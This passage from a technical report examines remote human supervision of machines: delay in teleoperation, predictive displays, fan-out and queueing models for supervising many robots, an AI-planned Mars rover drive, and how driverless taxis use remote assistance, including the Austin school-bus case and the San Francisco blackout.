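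Ji and colleagues propose stabilising the vehicle by adding an act-and-wait strategy to the operator's control. An act-and-wait controller makes a correction, then waits long enough for the effect to appear. This resembles what Ferrell's operators did, except that the vehicle keeps moving during the wait. The strategy is suitable for damping the swings caused by late steering, but it can't help the operator see a pedestrian any sooner.

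### Predictive displays

A predictive display adds an estimate of the machine's present state to the delayed picture the operator sees. A computer next to the operator immediately applies each command to a model of the machine and draws the predicted result over the picture. A remote driver might see an outline of the car where the real car will be when the latest command takes effect. Because the outline responds at once, the driver can steer it without repeating corrections. Neumeier cites Frederic Chucholowski, who compared displays for remotely driven vehicles and found that a predictive display can help compensate for delay.

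The prediction depends on the model's accuracy, and its errors grow with the delay. If the model overestimates a car's speed by 5% at 50 kilometres an hour, the outline is about 20 centimetres too far ahead after 0.3 seconds and 2 metres too far ahead after 3 seconds. The prediction also requires an accurate estimate of the delay. If the network suddenly takes 100 milliseconds longer than estimated, the outline is off by another 1.4 metres at that speed.

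A model of the car doesn't predict what other people will do. If a child runs into the road, the operator sees the child only when the picture arrives, however accurately the display predicts the car's position. A display could also project the paths of other road users, but those projections would rest on guesses about their intentions.

Remote arms have a similar weakness. A computer can predict an arm's movement through empty space quite well, since the motors roughly follow their commands. Contact is harder to predict. Whether a peg slides into a hole or jams against its edge may depend on a difference of less than a millimetre that the camera never showed. Predictive displays are therefore likely to save more time on carrying objects than on positioning them, although Black found that delay did the most harm to positioning.

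### Lost, infrequent and noisy signals

Messages may also arrive damaged, less often than planned, or not at all. The harm depends on how much the machine relies on each message. The quarry vehicle's joystick sends 25 messages a second, so a two-second gap loses 50 steering commands while the vehicle is moving. The same gap has no effect on a vehicle that is halfway through a ten-minute list of waypoints.

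*An Analysis of Degraded Communication Channels in Human-Robot Teaming* (Young, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) compared the effects of dropping signals, sending them less often, and adding noise in a pilot study with nine people. Participants controlled a robotic wheelchair from a fixed operator station while also watching a set of gauges for faults. Low-level control needed continuous input, mid-level control needed separate commands at a lower rate, and high-level control left more of the work to the robot.

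Dropped signals made control less safe and less effective where the robot needed continuous, detailed input. Sending signals less often created a trade-off between safety and performance under low- and mid-level control. Noise affected safety under high-level control, because the person was not continually correcting the robot. A small error in one joystick message lasts only until the next message arrives, but an error in a destination may send the robot to the wrong place before anyone notices. A more autonomous machine is therefore less vulnerable to gaps in the signal, but each command it receives matters more.

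The integrity checks described in the first section change this comparison. A receiver that checks messages discards any that noise has damaged, so they are lost, and the sender can resend them. Resending works for a destination, which is still valid two seconds later, but an old steering command is no longer useful and may be dangerous if the vehicle carries it out late.

Young and colleagues also trained a neural network to recognise which of the three faults was affecting the link. It was right 90% of the time when people used low-level commands. A robot with this ability could take over more of the driving when signals start to drop out, and ask the person to confirm a destination when the link is noisy. The study did not show that adapting to faults this way works in practice, and its nine participants were too few to measure the safety effects precisely.

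### Spacecraft

In spaceflight, a signal's round trip may take longer than the event that needs a decision. Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals in November 2023 about how they choose a robot's level of autonomy (*Robot, Take the Joystick*). One described a mission with a lag of an hour or more and operations that last only a few minutes. By the time people on Earth learn that such an operation has begun, it is over, so the spacecraft has to do everything itself.

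Delay thus sets a minimum level of autonomy, but other factors influence how far designers go beyond it. According to the interviewees, spacecraft computers often lack the power for complex decisions, and new machines may start under closer human control while engineers collect data. Autonomy can also cost more than it saves, especially on a one-off mission; one interviewee compared it to "spending $100 to save a nickel." Another said that their company let people abort an operation to increase trust, although an abort at the wrong moment could put the spacecraft at greater risk. A human veto over a slow link therefore doesn't always improve safety. Five interviews can't show how common these views are.

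Signals also grow fainter with distance, so they carry fewer bits per second, and routine reports occupy a large antenna on Earth for longer. For this reason, NASA's Deep Space 1, an experimental probe launched in 1998, tested a beacon that sent one of a few tones to indicate how urgently the probe needed attention from the ground. With four possible tones, each carries just two bits. A receiver can detect a steady tone in a signal too weak for detailed data, and controllers need to request full telemetry only when the tone indicates that the probe needs attention.

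The beacon saves capacity because software on the spacecraft, rather than controllers on the ground, checks whether something is wrong. Controllers who read the full telemetry might notice a temperature rising slowly before it crosses any limit. With a beacon, they depend on the software to detect the problem, and if it fails to, they receive the tone for normal operation.

NASA's Perseverance rover does most of its driving on Mars with its own navigation system. People on Earth usually give it waypoints, and its cameras and software find a way past obstacles between them. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested whether a generative AI model could choose the waypoints. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, they gave a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, the same images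 and data that human planners use. The model was Anthropic's Claude, which also wrote the commands for the rover, according to the company's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

Perseverance carried out its AI-planned drives on Mars on 8 and 10 December. The second drive covered 246 metres, according to NASA, and *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that it took two and a half hours. Anthropic says a signal takes about 20 minutes to travel one way. At that delay, an operator who drove the same distance one metre at a time, waiting for a picture after each move, would have spent nearly seven days waiting.

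That saving came from the rover's ability to follow a whole route without help, while the AI planner saved work on Earth. NASA describes the route as made without input from human route planners, but Particle.news' *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude*, a news digest, reports that engineers reviewed the commands, adjusted them slightly and tested the plan on a digital copy of the rover before sending it. It also reports that the planner cut route-planning time roughly in half. Two drives are too few to show how often such a planner would choose a dangerous route, or how often reviewers would catch it.

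The planning took place on Earth both before and after the change, so the demonstration gave the rover no new decisions to make. The engineers still decided whether to use the route, with or without changes, and when to send it. The rover controlled its own wheels once it had the commands. If it had run into trouble it did not recognise, the first sign would have taken 20 minutes to reach Earth, and an order to stop would have taken another 20 to reach the rover. At the average speed of the 10 December drive, the rover would have travelled about 65 metres in those 40 minutes.

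## How many machines can one person supervise?

Once a machine can work alone for a few minutes, its supervisor has time for a second machine, and perhaps for as many as ten in total. Even if the communication link can serve them all, the number one person can supervise depends on how often each machine needs attention and how long the person takes to deal with it.

### How often a person has to look

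In 1964, John Senders modelled a person watching a panel of instruments. His model assumes the person reads one instrument at a time, and it uses a theorem from signal theory to work out how often they must read each one. If the fastest part of a signal repeats W times a second, an observer needs at least 2W readings a second to reconstruct it. Engineers call W the signal's bandwidth, which is not the same as the data rate of a link. If the fastest swings of a tank's temperature take 20 seconds, W is 0.05 and the observer must look at the gauge at least every ten seconds.

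If each look takes half a second, that gauge takes 5% of the observer's time, and twenty such gauges take all of it. A gauge that changes twice as fast takes twice as much time. The limit depends on how fast the gauges change as well as how many there are.

People can often manage with fewer looks. Someone who only wants to know whether the temperature has passed a limit doesn't need to reconstruct the whole temperature curve, and can wait longer between looks when the reading is far from the limit. If two gauges always move together, checking one is enough. But people forget readings, and sometimes look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

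The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour is limited to about 10 bits per second. A fast typist who hits ten keys a second produces about that much, because English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit. The compressed video in the quarry example carries 300,000 times as much information per second.

One objection is that such an estimate counts only the choices someone has decided to list, so a different list would change the number. The typist's 10 bits describe the keys pressed but not the path and force of each finger, which the nervous system also has to control.

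The estimate is also of little use for deciding how much a machine should send. A supervisor may need a detailed picture to decide whether a flooded track is safe, even though the answer is only one bit. A limit of 10 bits per second would therefore restrict how fast a person can make decisions, but it would not determine how much evidence each decision requires.

### From attention to fan-out

A semi-independent machine loads its supervisor in much the same way as a gauge loads an observer, with a spell of attention followed by an interval without any. Interaction time is how long a person must attend to one machine before leaving it alone again, and neglect time is how long the machine then works acceptably without attention. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine the two into the share of a person's time that one machine takes:

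attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).

Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once, is the inverse of this share.

Suppose a survey vehicle needs 30 seconds of attention and then works alone for 270 seconds, its neglect time. It needs attention for 30 of every 300 seconds, so the attention demand is 10% and the fan-out is 10. During the neglect time, the operator can attend to nine other vehicles for 30 seconds each before returning to the first.

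A designer could raise fan-out from 10 to 19 by either halving the interaction time to 15 seconds or doubling the neglect time to 9 minutes. The two times may not be independent, though. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator has less free time than before.

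*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) classes a team of different machines as infeasible if any machine's neglect time is shorter than the total interaction time of all the others. This test assumes that the operator visits every machine once per round, which can be too strict. Suppose three machines each need 30 seconds of attention, and the first can work alone for 45 seconds while the other two can work alone for 270. This team fails the test because serving the other two takes 60 seconds. Yet the operator could return to the first machine after serving each of the others, and so never leave it for more than 30 seconds.

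### Measuring neglect and interaction

Interaction time is hard to measure because the operator spends most of it thinking. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) divides it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling that robot's situation, working out what it should do, and giving the command, of which mouse clicks show only the last.

To measure neglect time, Olsen and Wood placed simulated robots at random in a maze, gave them random goals and timed how long they kept making progress. These times were consistently longer than the periods for which people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that operators redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end, and gave them short tasks because they did not trust them with longer ones. The method also had no good way to account for time when a robot was moving but its operator was still watching it.

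The researchers therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They measured fan-out by giving each person 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to use, and counting how many were active on average. Some early paid volunteers did not try very hard, so the researchers organised races with cash prizes.

In each set of races, eight people used robots to search mazes for ten targets. There were three kinds of robot, all with identical controls. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, bouncing robots could get around small ones, and planning robots looked a short distance ahead and worked out a route.

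| Robot | Activity time, denser maze | Fan-out, denser maze (35% obstacles) | Fan-out, more open maze (22% obstacles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bouncing | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Planning | 14.4 | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Dividing activity time by fan-out estimates the effort each interaction takes. The result was between 2.7 and 3.4 for every robot in both mazes, with no statistically significant differences between robots within either maze. Olsen and Wood took this to support their formula, since robots with identical controls should require similar effort.

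The support is weaker than it looks. If each command starts one spell of activity, the average number of active robots must equal the rate of commands multiplied by the average length of a spell. Activity time divided by fan-out is therefore just the average time between commands. The experiment usefully showed that people gave commands at about the same pace whichever robot they had, but it did not independently measure the length of an interaction.

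The measure did change when the display was worse. When a smaller screen forced people to scroll around the maze, the effort per interaction rose by 25% to 46%, and the fan-out for planning robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0.

A higher fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots, people kept 4.4 active on average at the lowest speed and only 1.6 at five times that speed. Based on the number of active robots multiplied by their speed, the faster group covered almost twice as much ground. The slow robots had a higher fan-out mainly because they took longer to reach an obstacle.

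Crandall and colleagues measured the effects of neglect directly by controlling when a person could return to a robot. In their first experiment, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes. Whenever a student finished with a robot, the software blocked access to it for a set interval, which the student spent guiding a second robot or doing two-digit sums. The researchers could then plot how a robot's performance fell during neglect and recovered with attention.

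After 30 seconds without attention, a robot following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40% of its capacity. A robot driven by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, was at or near zero. A machine's neglect time therefore depends on how much performance its owner will accept. An owner who accepts 40% of capacity can leave the waypoint robot alone for 30 seconds, while one who insists on more must return sooner and will get a lower fan-out from the same machine.

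The team repeated the measurements with eight people and a real robot in a condemned building. The waypoint robot's performance again held up better under neglect, but its peak was lower than that of the robot directed at each junction. The real robot could not always determine its own position accurately, so it sometimes misplaced the waypoints people had marked on the map.

### Waiting for the operator

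In practice, machines wait for the operator's attention. The basic formula leaves out this waiting because it assumes that the operator reaches every machine just as its neglect time runs out. *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) measured the waiting in an experiment with 12 people and teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze and get out. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for examining a robot's video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end.

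The first three columns of times below come from the experiment. The last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Robots in team | Interaction time | Neglect time | Waiting time | Share of time the operator was busy | Fan-out by the basic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 s | 22.3 s | 8.7 s | 74% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 16.9 s | 36.6 s | 26.9 s | 84% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 15.8 s | 44.7 s | 45.0 s | 90% | 3.8 |
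| 8 | 15.7 s | 52.2 s | 67.6 s | 93% | 4.3 |

The best results came from teams of four to six robots. Operators with six or eight collected more objects than those with four, but also left more robots behind. Each robot in a team of eight spent half its time waiting.

The basic formula gives estimates from 2.2 to 4.3, depending on which team's measurements are used. One correction, by Cummings and others, adds waiting time to interaction time before dividing. With the same measurements, its estimates vary less, from 1.6 to 1.8, but are far too low. This is probably because the operator can help another robot while one waits, so waiting doesn't use up the operator's time.

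Robots wait either because the operator knows they need help but is busy with another robot, or because the operator has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed. Alerts can restore what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, the operator's knowledge of what is happening, but they don't shorten the queue of robots waiting for a busy operator. The display in this experiment already showed next to each robot's button whether it had finished its task, found an object or needed to leave the maze. With eight robots, operators were busy about 93% of the time, so even a perfect alert could have helped them use only the remaining 7%.

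Faster interactions probably offered a larger gain. People who found cities quickly tended to score higher, and Crandall and Cummings suggest that software could help operators identify targets in video.

Serving the robots in a better order might also help. In simulations from *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, robots surveyed an area much faster under one scheduling rule than when the operator helped them on a first-come, first-served basis. But a real operator would have to accept the computer's choice of robot, and might spend time working out why it chose that one.

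Queueing theory can be used to calculate the expected waiting in the ten-vehicle example. Suppose interaction still averages 30 seconds and neglect 270 seconds, but both times vary at random and the machines need attention independently of one another. Engineers first used the standard model for this case for a mechanic looking after a row of factory machines. It gives the following averages.

| Machines assigned to the operator | Working alone | Receiving attention | Waiting | Average wait per call |
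|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 16 s |
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 61 s |
| 15 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 159 s |

With ten machines, the ideal schedule keeps nine working alone while the tenth gets attention. Random timing reduces the average number working to 7.5. Adding five more machines raises that number by only about 1.3 and increases the average wait to more than two and a half minutes. Whether the extra machines are worthwhile depends on the effects of waiting. A parked survey vehicle loses some time, but a vehicle blocking a road holds up everyone behind it.

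This also helps to explain why the scheduling paper found that the largest useful team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. When calls come at random, an operator with ten machines has some idle moments that could be spent on extra machines. An owner who cares only about total output may therefore use more machines than the formula gives, while one who needs quick answers has to use fewer.

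### Switching attention and sharing the work

An operator who turns to a new machine must first recall what it was doing. Crandall and colleagues show that a robot's performance may keep falling during this switching time. If each switch in the ten-vehicle example took 15 seconds on top of the 30-second interaction, the fan-out would fall from 10 to 7. If the vehicle's work also got worse during the switch, the operator would have to start 15 seconds sooner, and the fan-out would be 6.7.

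Evidence is mixed on whether switching between machines takes more effort in larger teams, where the operator has more situations to remember. Olsen and Wood found some sign that it does. With the bouncing robots, effort per interaction was 3.5 when people kept 4.4 robots active and 2.5 when they kept 1.6 active. Crandall and Cummings found that interactions got slightly shorter as teams grew, while switching times stayed at about 1.7 seconds for every team size. Busy operators may have hurried, so the shorter interactions were not necessarily better.

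Operators can reduce waiting by sharing a fleet. In the queueing example, when two people supervise ten machines each, a machine that calls for help waits 61 seconds on average. If they share all twenty machines, the average wait falls to 42 seconds, because either person can answer a call while the other is busy. The number of machines working alone rises from 15.0 to 15.8.

An operator who has not dealt with a machine before may need longer to understand its situation. If sharing adds just three seconds to each interaction, the gain in working machines disappears. Operators who share a team of machines therefore need a record from which the next operator can quickly learn what a machine was doing and what its last supervisor told it. This record adds to the communication between operators, even if the machines send nothing more.

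### The machine's limit and the person's estimate

In Crandall and Cummings' experiment, the average neglect time rose from 22 seconds in teams of two to 52 seconds in teams of eight, although the robots were equally capable. Operators with two robots could return to one before it finished, while those with eight had to leave it alone. Measured neglect time therefore depends on the person's habits as well as the machine's abilities.

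*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) models fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, using both how long a robot can work by itself and how long a person estimates it can. In this model, the robot's actual ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the number a person supervises falls further below that limit as the gap between ability and estimate grows.

In the ten-vehicle example, misjudging how long a vehicle can work alone, in either direction, can halve the number in use. Suppose each vehicle can work alone for 270 seconds, but the operator trusts it for only 120. Each vehicle then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention in every 150, so the operator can manage only five. If the operator instead expects 270 seconds but each vehicle stops after 120, the operator can still visit ten vehicles in turn. However, each is in use for only 150 seconds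 of a 300-second cycle, so on average five are in use. More capable vehicles would correct the second error but not the first.

*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) presents a computer game based on an escape room. The player sends robots to collect keys and open locks before time runs out. In the first version, the player also estimates how long each robot will work alone. The game hides the robots' actual movements between interactions to separate the time spent on a robot from the time spent casually watching it. It counts the active robots every second and uses that count as the measured fan-out.

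Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out and that their own model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a different test with more uncertainty. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports that the new model predicted significantly better than the old ones across three experiments.

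Some of that improvement is expected because the new model includes a measurement of the operator that the older ones lack. The extra measurement also makes the model harder to use in advance. A manufacturer can time how long a robot works alone, but has to observe trained operators to learn how long they will trust it to do so. That length of time may change after a few weeks of good service or a single bad accident.

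The new model still gives designers a reason to have machines report what they expect to do. A message such as "this section will take about four minutes" uses a few dozen bits and could bring the operator's estimate closer to the machine's real ability, if the forecast is reliable.

### Dependent machines, uneven demand and hidden errors

The basic formula treats machines as independent, so each adds the same amount of work. Crandall and colleagues tested this by using measurements from 13 people to predict how well others would manage three robots. Another 24 people then guided teams of three through mazes to collect nine goals. The predictions were close in the easiest mazes, but in harder ones, teams mostly or entirely of the less autonomous robots finished much faster than predicted.

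The operators used a strategy that the formula did not account for. Any robot could collect any goal, so they stationed the robots in different parts of the maze and moved whichever was closest when a new goal appeared. They could ignore a robot for as long as no goal appeared near it. The predicted finishing times were wrong, but they still ranked the combinations of robots in almost the right order. The formula may therefore be better for comparing designs than for setting the size of a fleet.

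Supervision can also be harder when machines depend on one another. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* describes tasks in which a person manages close coordination among robots, so the work grows faster than the number of robots. Five vehicles that must keep clear of one another form 10 pairs that could collide, and ten vehicles form 45. The machines can take over some of this work by coordinating among themselves. The operator can also command them as a group, although Perkins found that this makes the individual members harder to observe and direct.

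A second assumption is that demand stays steady. The queueing example lets calls arrive at random but treats them as unrelated, whereas a storm or a power cut can leave many machines needing help at once. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticizes fan-out more generally for assuming ideal conditions. False alarms, for example, take up the operator's time without making any machine work better.

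The last assumption, that it is possible to tell when a machine is in trouble, matters most for safety. Olsen and Wood counted a simulated robot as making progress whenever it moved, which was reasonable in their maze because a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal. Their robots also never crashed. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot may approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end it will have to back out of. Such a robot is performing well by the usual measures, and it adds to the fan-out.

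If a machine can fail without any visible sign, the supervisor has to inspect it even without a request for help. Suppose the operator in the ten-vehicle example also inspects each vehicle for ten seconds in every five-minute cycle. Each vehicle then takes 40 seconds out of 300, so the fan-out falls from 10 to 7.5. An error that begins just after an inspection can still continue for almost five minutes, or longer if the next inspection misses it. A vehicle that could do serious damage within one minute would need an inspection every minute, and those inspections alone would take a sixth of the operator's time.

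## How do driverless taxis use remote human help, and when does it run out?

In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 70 people on duty at any time to help its 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per person, several times as many as each person managed in the fan-out experiments.

The ratio can be so high because the cars drive themselves and nobody watches a particular car. The software contacts a person, whom Waymo calls a remote assistance agent, only when a scene is ambiguous. But the figure of 43 doesn't measure fan-out, because some cars are parked or charging at any moment, and some agents belong to a response team that deals with collisions and the emergency services.

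### One request from start to finish

Much of what outsiders know about these requests comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that remote staff at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, can give a truck information or advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate it. Waymo's letter describes a similar arrangement for taxis in more detail.

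Suppose a taxi's lane is blocked by a row of cones that isn't on its map. Its software sends a request for help, which it may do as an extra check even when it could confidently continue. A dispatching system assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The easiest requests involve checking whether a car is clean or still occupied, and harder ones involve finding a path around an obstacle.

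The agent next looks at information from the car. At Motional, another taxi company, agents see the view from the car's outside cameras and sensors, and a plan the car's software proposes. Zoox, Amazon's taxi company, also lets its staff hear what the car's microphones pick up. The agent then answers yes or no, approves the plan, or suggests a different path.

Finally, the car's software compares the agent's advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects the advice. In one Waymo video, a car waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

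According to Waymo, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the problem before an agent answers. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the process to phoning a friend. The comparison fits when the car can continue without an answer. If the car has to wait for one, the person is in the loop for that decision, whatever the company calls the role. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, comes closer to acknowledging this role openly. Its agents can approve a manoeuvre outside the behaviour the company has cleared in advance.

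### Advice or remote driving

Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving, but Tesla allows it as a last resort. A Tesla operator can change the car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, or restart its systems. If none of this works, the operator can take direct control once the car has stopped or slowed to 2 mph, and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

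A low speed limit makes remote driving safer but not easy. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a round-trip latency of 300 milliseconds. That speed is within the range at which drivers in Neumeier's slalom began to steer more sharply as the delay grew. Tesla did not tell Markey what its latency is.

Waymo also makes a narrow exception. If a car stops in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at fixed angles, until it is out of the way. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had used this tool only in training.

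The safety researcher Philip Koopman thinks the distinction between advising and driving distracts from the main question, which is whether the car and its remote helper are acceptably safe together (*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, 2026). A person who tells a car that a road is clear can contribute to a crash without steering it.

Waymo's crash record reflects the combined performance of its cars and remote helpers, because the cars drove with help available. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports the company's claim of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. If the company's comparison is sound, this is strong evidence about ordinary driving. But it gives little idea of how the cars would behave if help arrived late, and a crash count leaves out harm such as a blocked ambulance.

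### Published latencies and secret request rates

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) collected the companies' latency figures. The round-trip column in the table below is a rough estimate that doubles the one-way figure, except for Motional, whose latency differs by direction.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Approximate round trip | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
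| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | 300 ms | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | 500 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | 380 ms | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tesla | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

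Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer. Its foreign agents, about half of the total, work in the Philippines. Waymo argues that the layout of the network matters much more than distance, because its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. But light in an optical fibre takes at least 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 kilometres between California and the Philippines, so distance probably accounts for about half of the extra 100 milliseconds.

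Markey's office warns that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing the simulator experiment by Neumeier and colleagues. The limit recommended in that research applies to the round trip, so it should be compared with the third column. Only May Mobility's typical figure is clearly below the limit. But the limit is for people who steer, and Markey's office acknowledges that nobody has established one for people who give advice.

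When a remote agent gives advice, the agent's thinking time matters more than the delay in the link. If the agent takes ten seconds to study a scene, an extra tenth of a second each way lengthens the exchange by 2%. A pedestrian can cross the road during those ten seconds, so the car has to check the scene again before it moves, however fast the link is. Waymo says its cars avoid collisions themselves and ask for help for other reasons.

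All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, which would be the more useful number. Waymo called it a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time. May Mobility argued that companies count such events differently, so the figures could mislead.

Motional reported that unusual fixed obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. This suggests that its cars got better at driving around these obstacles, but the share would also fall if other kinds of request increased.

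The number of agents sets only a loose upper limit on how often the cars ask for help. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week in February 2026, or about 400 miles every minute. If each answer took 20 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer one request for every two miles driven. The true rate may be a small fraction of that, but outsiders can't tell how small.

### Wrong advice about a school bus

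All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that a car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk." A case in Austin, Texas, shows the limits of that safeguard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

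Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, and its software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

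Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved off.

It seems unlikely that a slow link or an agent without an American driving licence explains the mistake, though Markey's office asked about both. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, not in the Philippines, and a picture half a second old would probably still have shown the stop arms. NTSB has given only a preliminary account and has not said what the agent saw or why the answer was wrong.

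The car's software can check some kinds of advice much better than others, and its checks are weakest on the questions where the car most needs help. If an agent suggests a path, the sensors can detect a cyclist in it. But in Austin the agent was supplying a fact that the software could not establish with confidence, so the software had little independent evidence for rejecting a wrong answer.

A mistaken "No" was also much worse than a mistaken "Yes", because it sent the car past a place where children might be crossing, while a mistaken "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left. Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each agent were independently wrong once in a hundred cases, both would be wrong only once in ten thousand. However, their errors might not be independent, since both could be relying on the same poor camera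 view, and each such question would take twice as much of the agents' time.

The January case was one of many school-bus violations by Waymo cars in Austin. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen that month, including at least four after a software update in November 2025. Waymo said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. There is no public count of how many of the other violations followed an agent's answer. Markey had asked Waymo for every crash or near miss that remote assistance contributed to, but Waymo withheld its answer as confidential.

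### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

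The cars could also request confirmation from an agent that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion, which halted traffic around them.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) has published the city's account of the blackout, from a public hearing in March 2026. According to that account, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to go out and retrieve a car by hand, and the city's emergency workers moved at least two themselves. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused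 the blackout.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge also delayed answers on the telephone line that police and firefighters use to reach the company. City officials said one response took almost an hour. Emergency crews who needed a car moved therefore had to wait for help at the same time as the cars did.

Waymo suspended its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending cars information about regional power cuts to help them cross dark junctions with less delay. It also promised better emergency procedures, gave its telephone staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. At the hearing its representatives apologised but declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each agent served, or when the company would have more capacity.

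The blackout complicates the idea that agents only give advice. The cars controlled their own movements throughout, and a driver with the same instructions could have treated every junction as a four-way stop. But some cars stood still because they were waiting for an agent's answer. This precaution delays a single car by a few seconds, but it can block a street when hundreds of cars use it at once.

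### How a small excess becomes a long queue

Waymo has not published the number of requests it received that day, but suppose 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request. Each can answer three requests a minute, so together they can answer 210, and a backlog builds up when requests arrive faster than that.

The agents can answer 210 requests a minute, so they can keep up with 200. If the requests arrive at random and vary in length, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of less than four seconds. If a power cut raises the rate by just a fifth, to 240, the queue grows by 30 requests a minute and reaches 900 after half an hour. A car that joins the queue at that point waits about 4 minutes 17 seconds.

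The queue also persists after requests slow down. If the rate then falls to 150 a minute, the agents can answer 60 more requests a minute than arrive, so they need 15 minutes to clear the backlog. A queue can also form without a rise in requests. If the scenes are confusing and each answer takes 30 seconds instead of 20, the agents can clear only 140 requests a minute, so a queue forms at a rate of 200.

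A real queue might grow more slowly, because a waiting car usually sends no further requests. If the 240 requests a minute came from 3,000 cars that each sent one every 12.5 minutes, this effect would stop the queue at about 300 cars. The queue might also grow more quickly, because stalled cars block streets and other cars may then need help getting around the jam.

### Why the average is misleading

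Average demand would not have revealed the danger. Suppose that on a normal day each of 3,000 cars needs one answer an hour. That makes 50 requests a minute, enough to keep about 17 of the 70 agents busy. If the cars need help independently of one another, chance will typically move the total about seven above or below 50. Requests would practically never exceed the agents' limit of 210 a minute.

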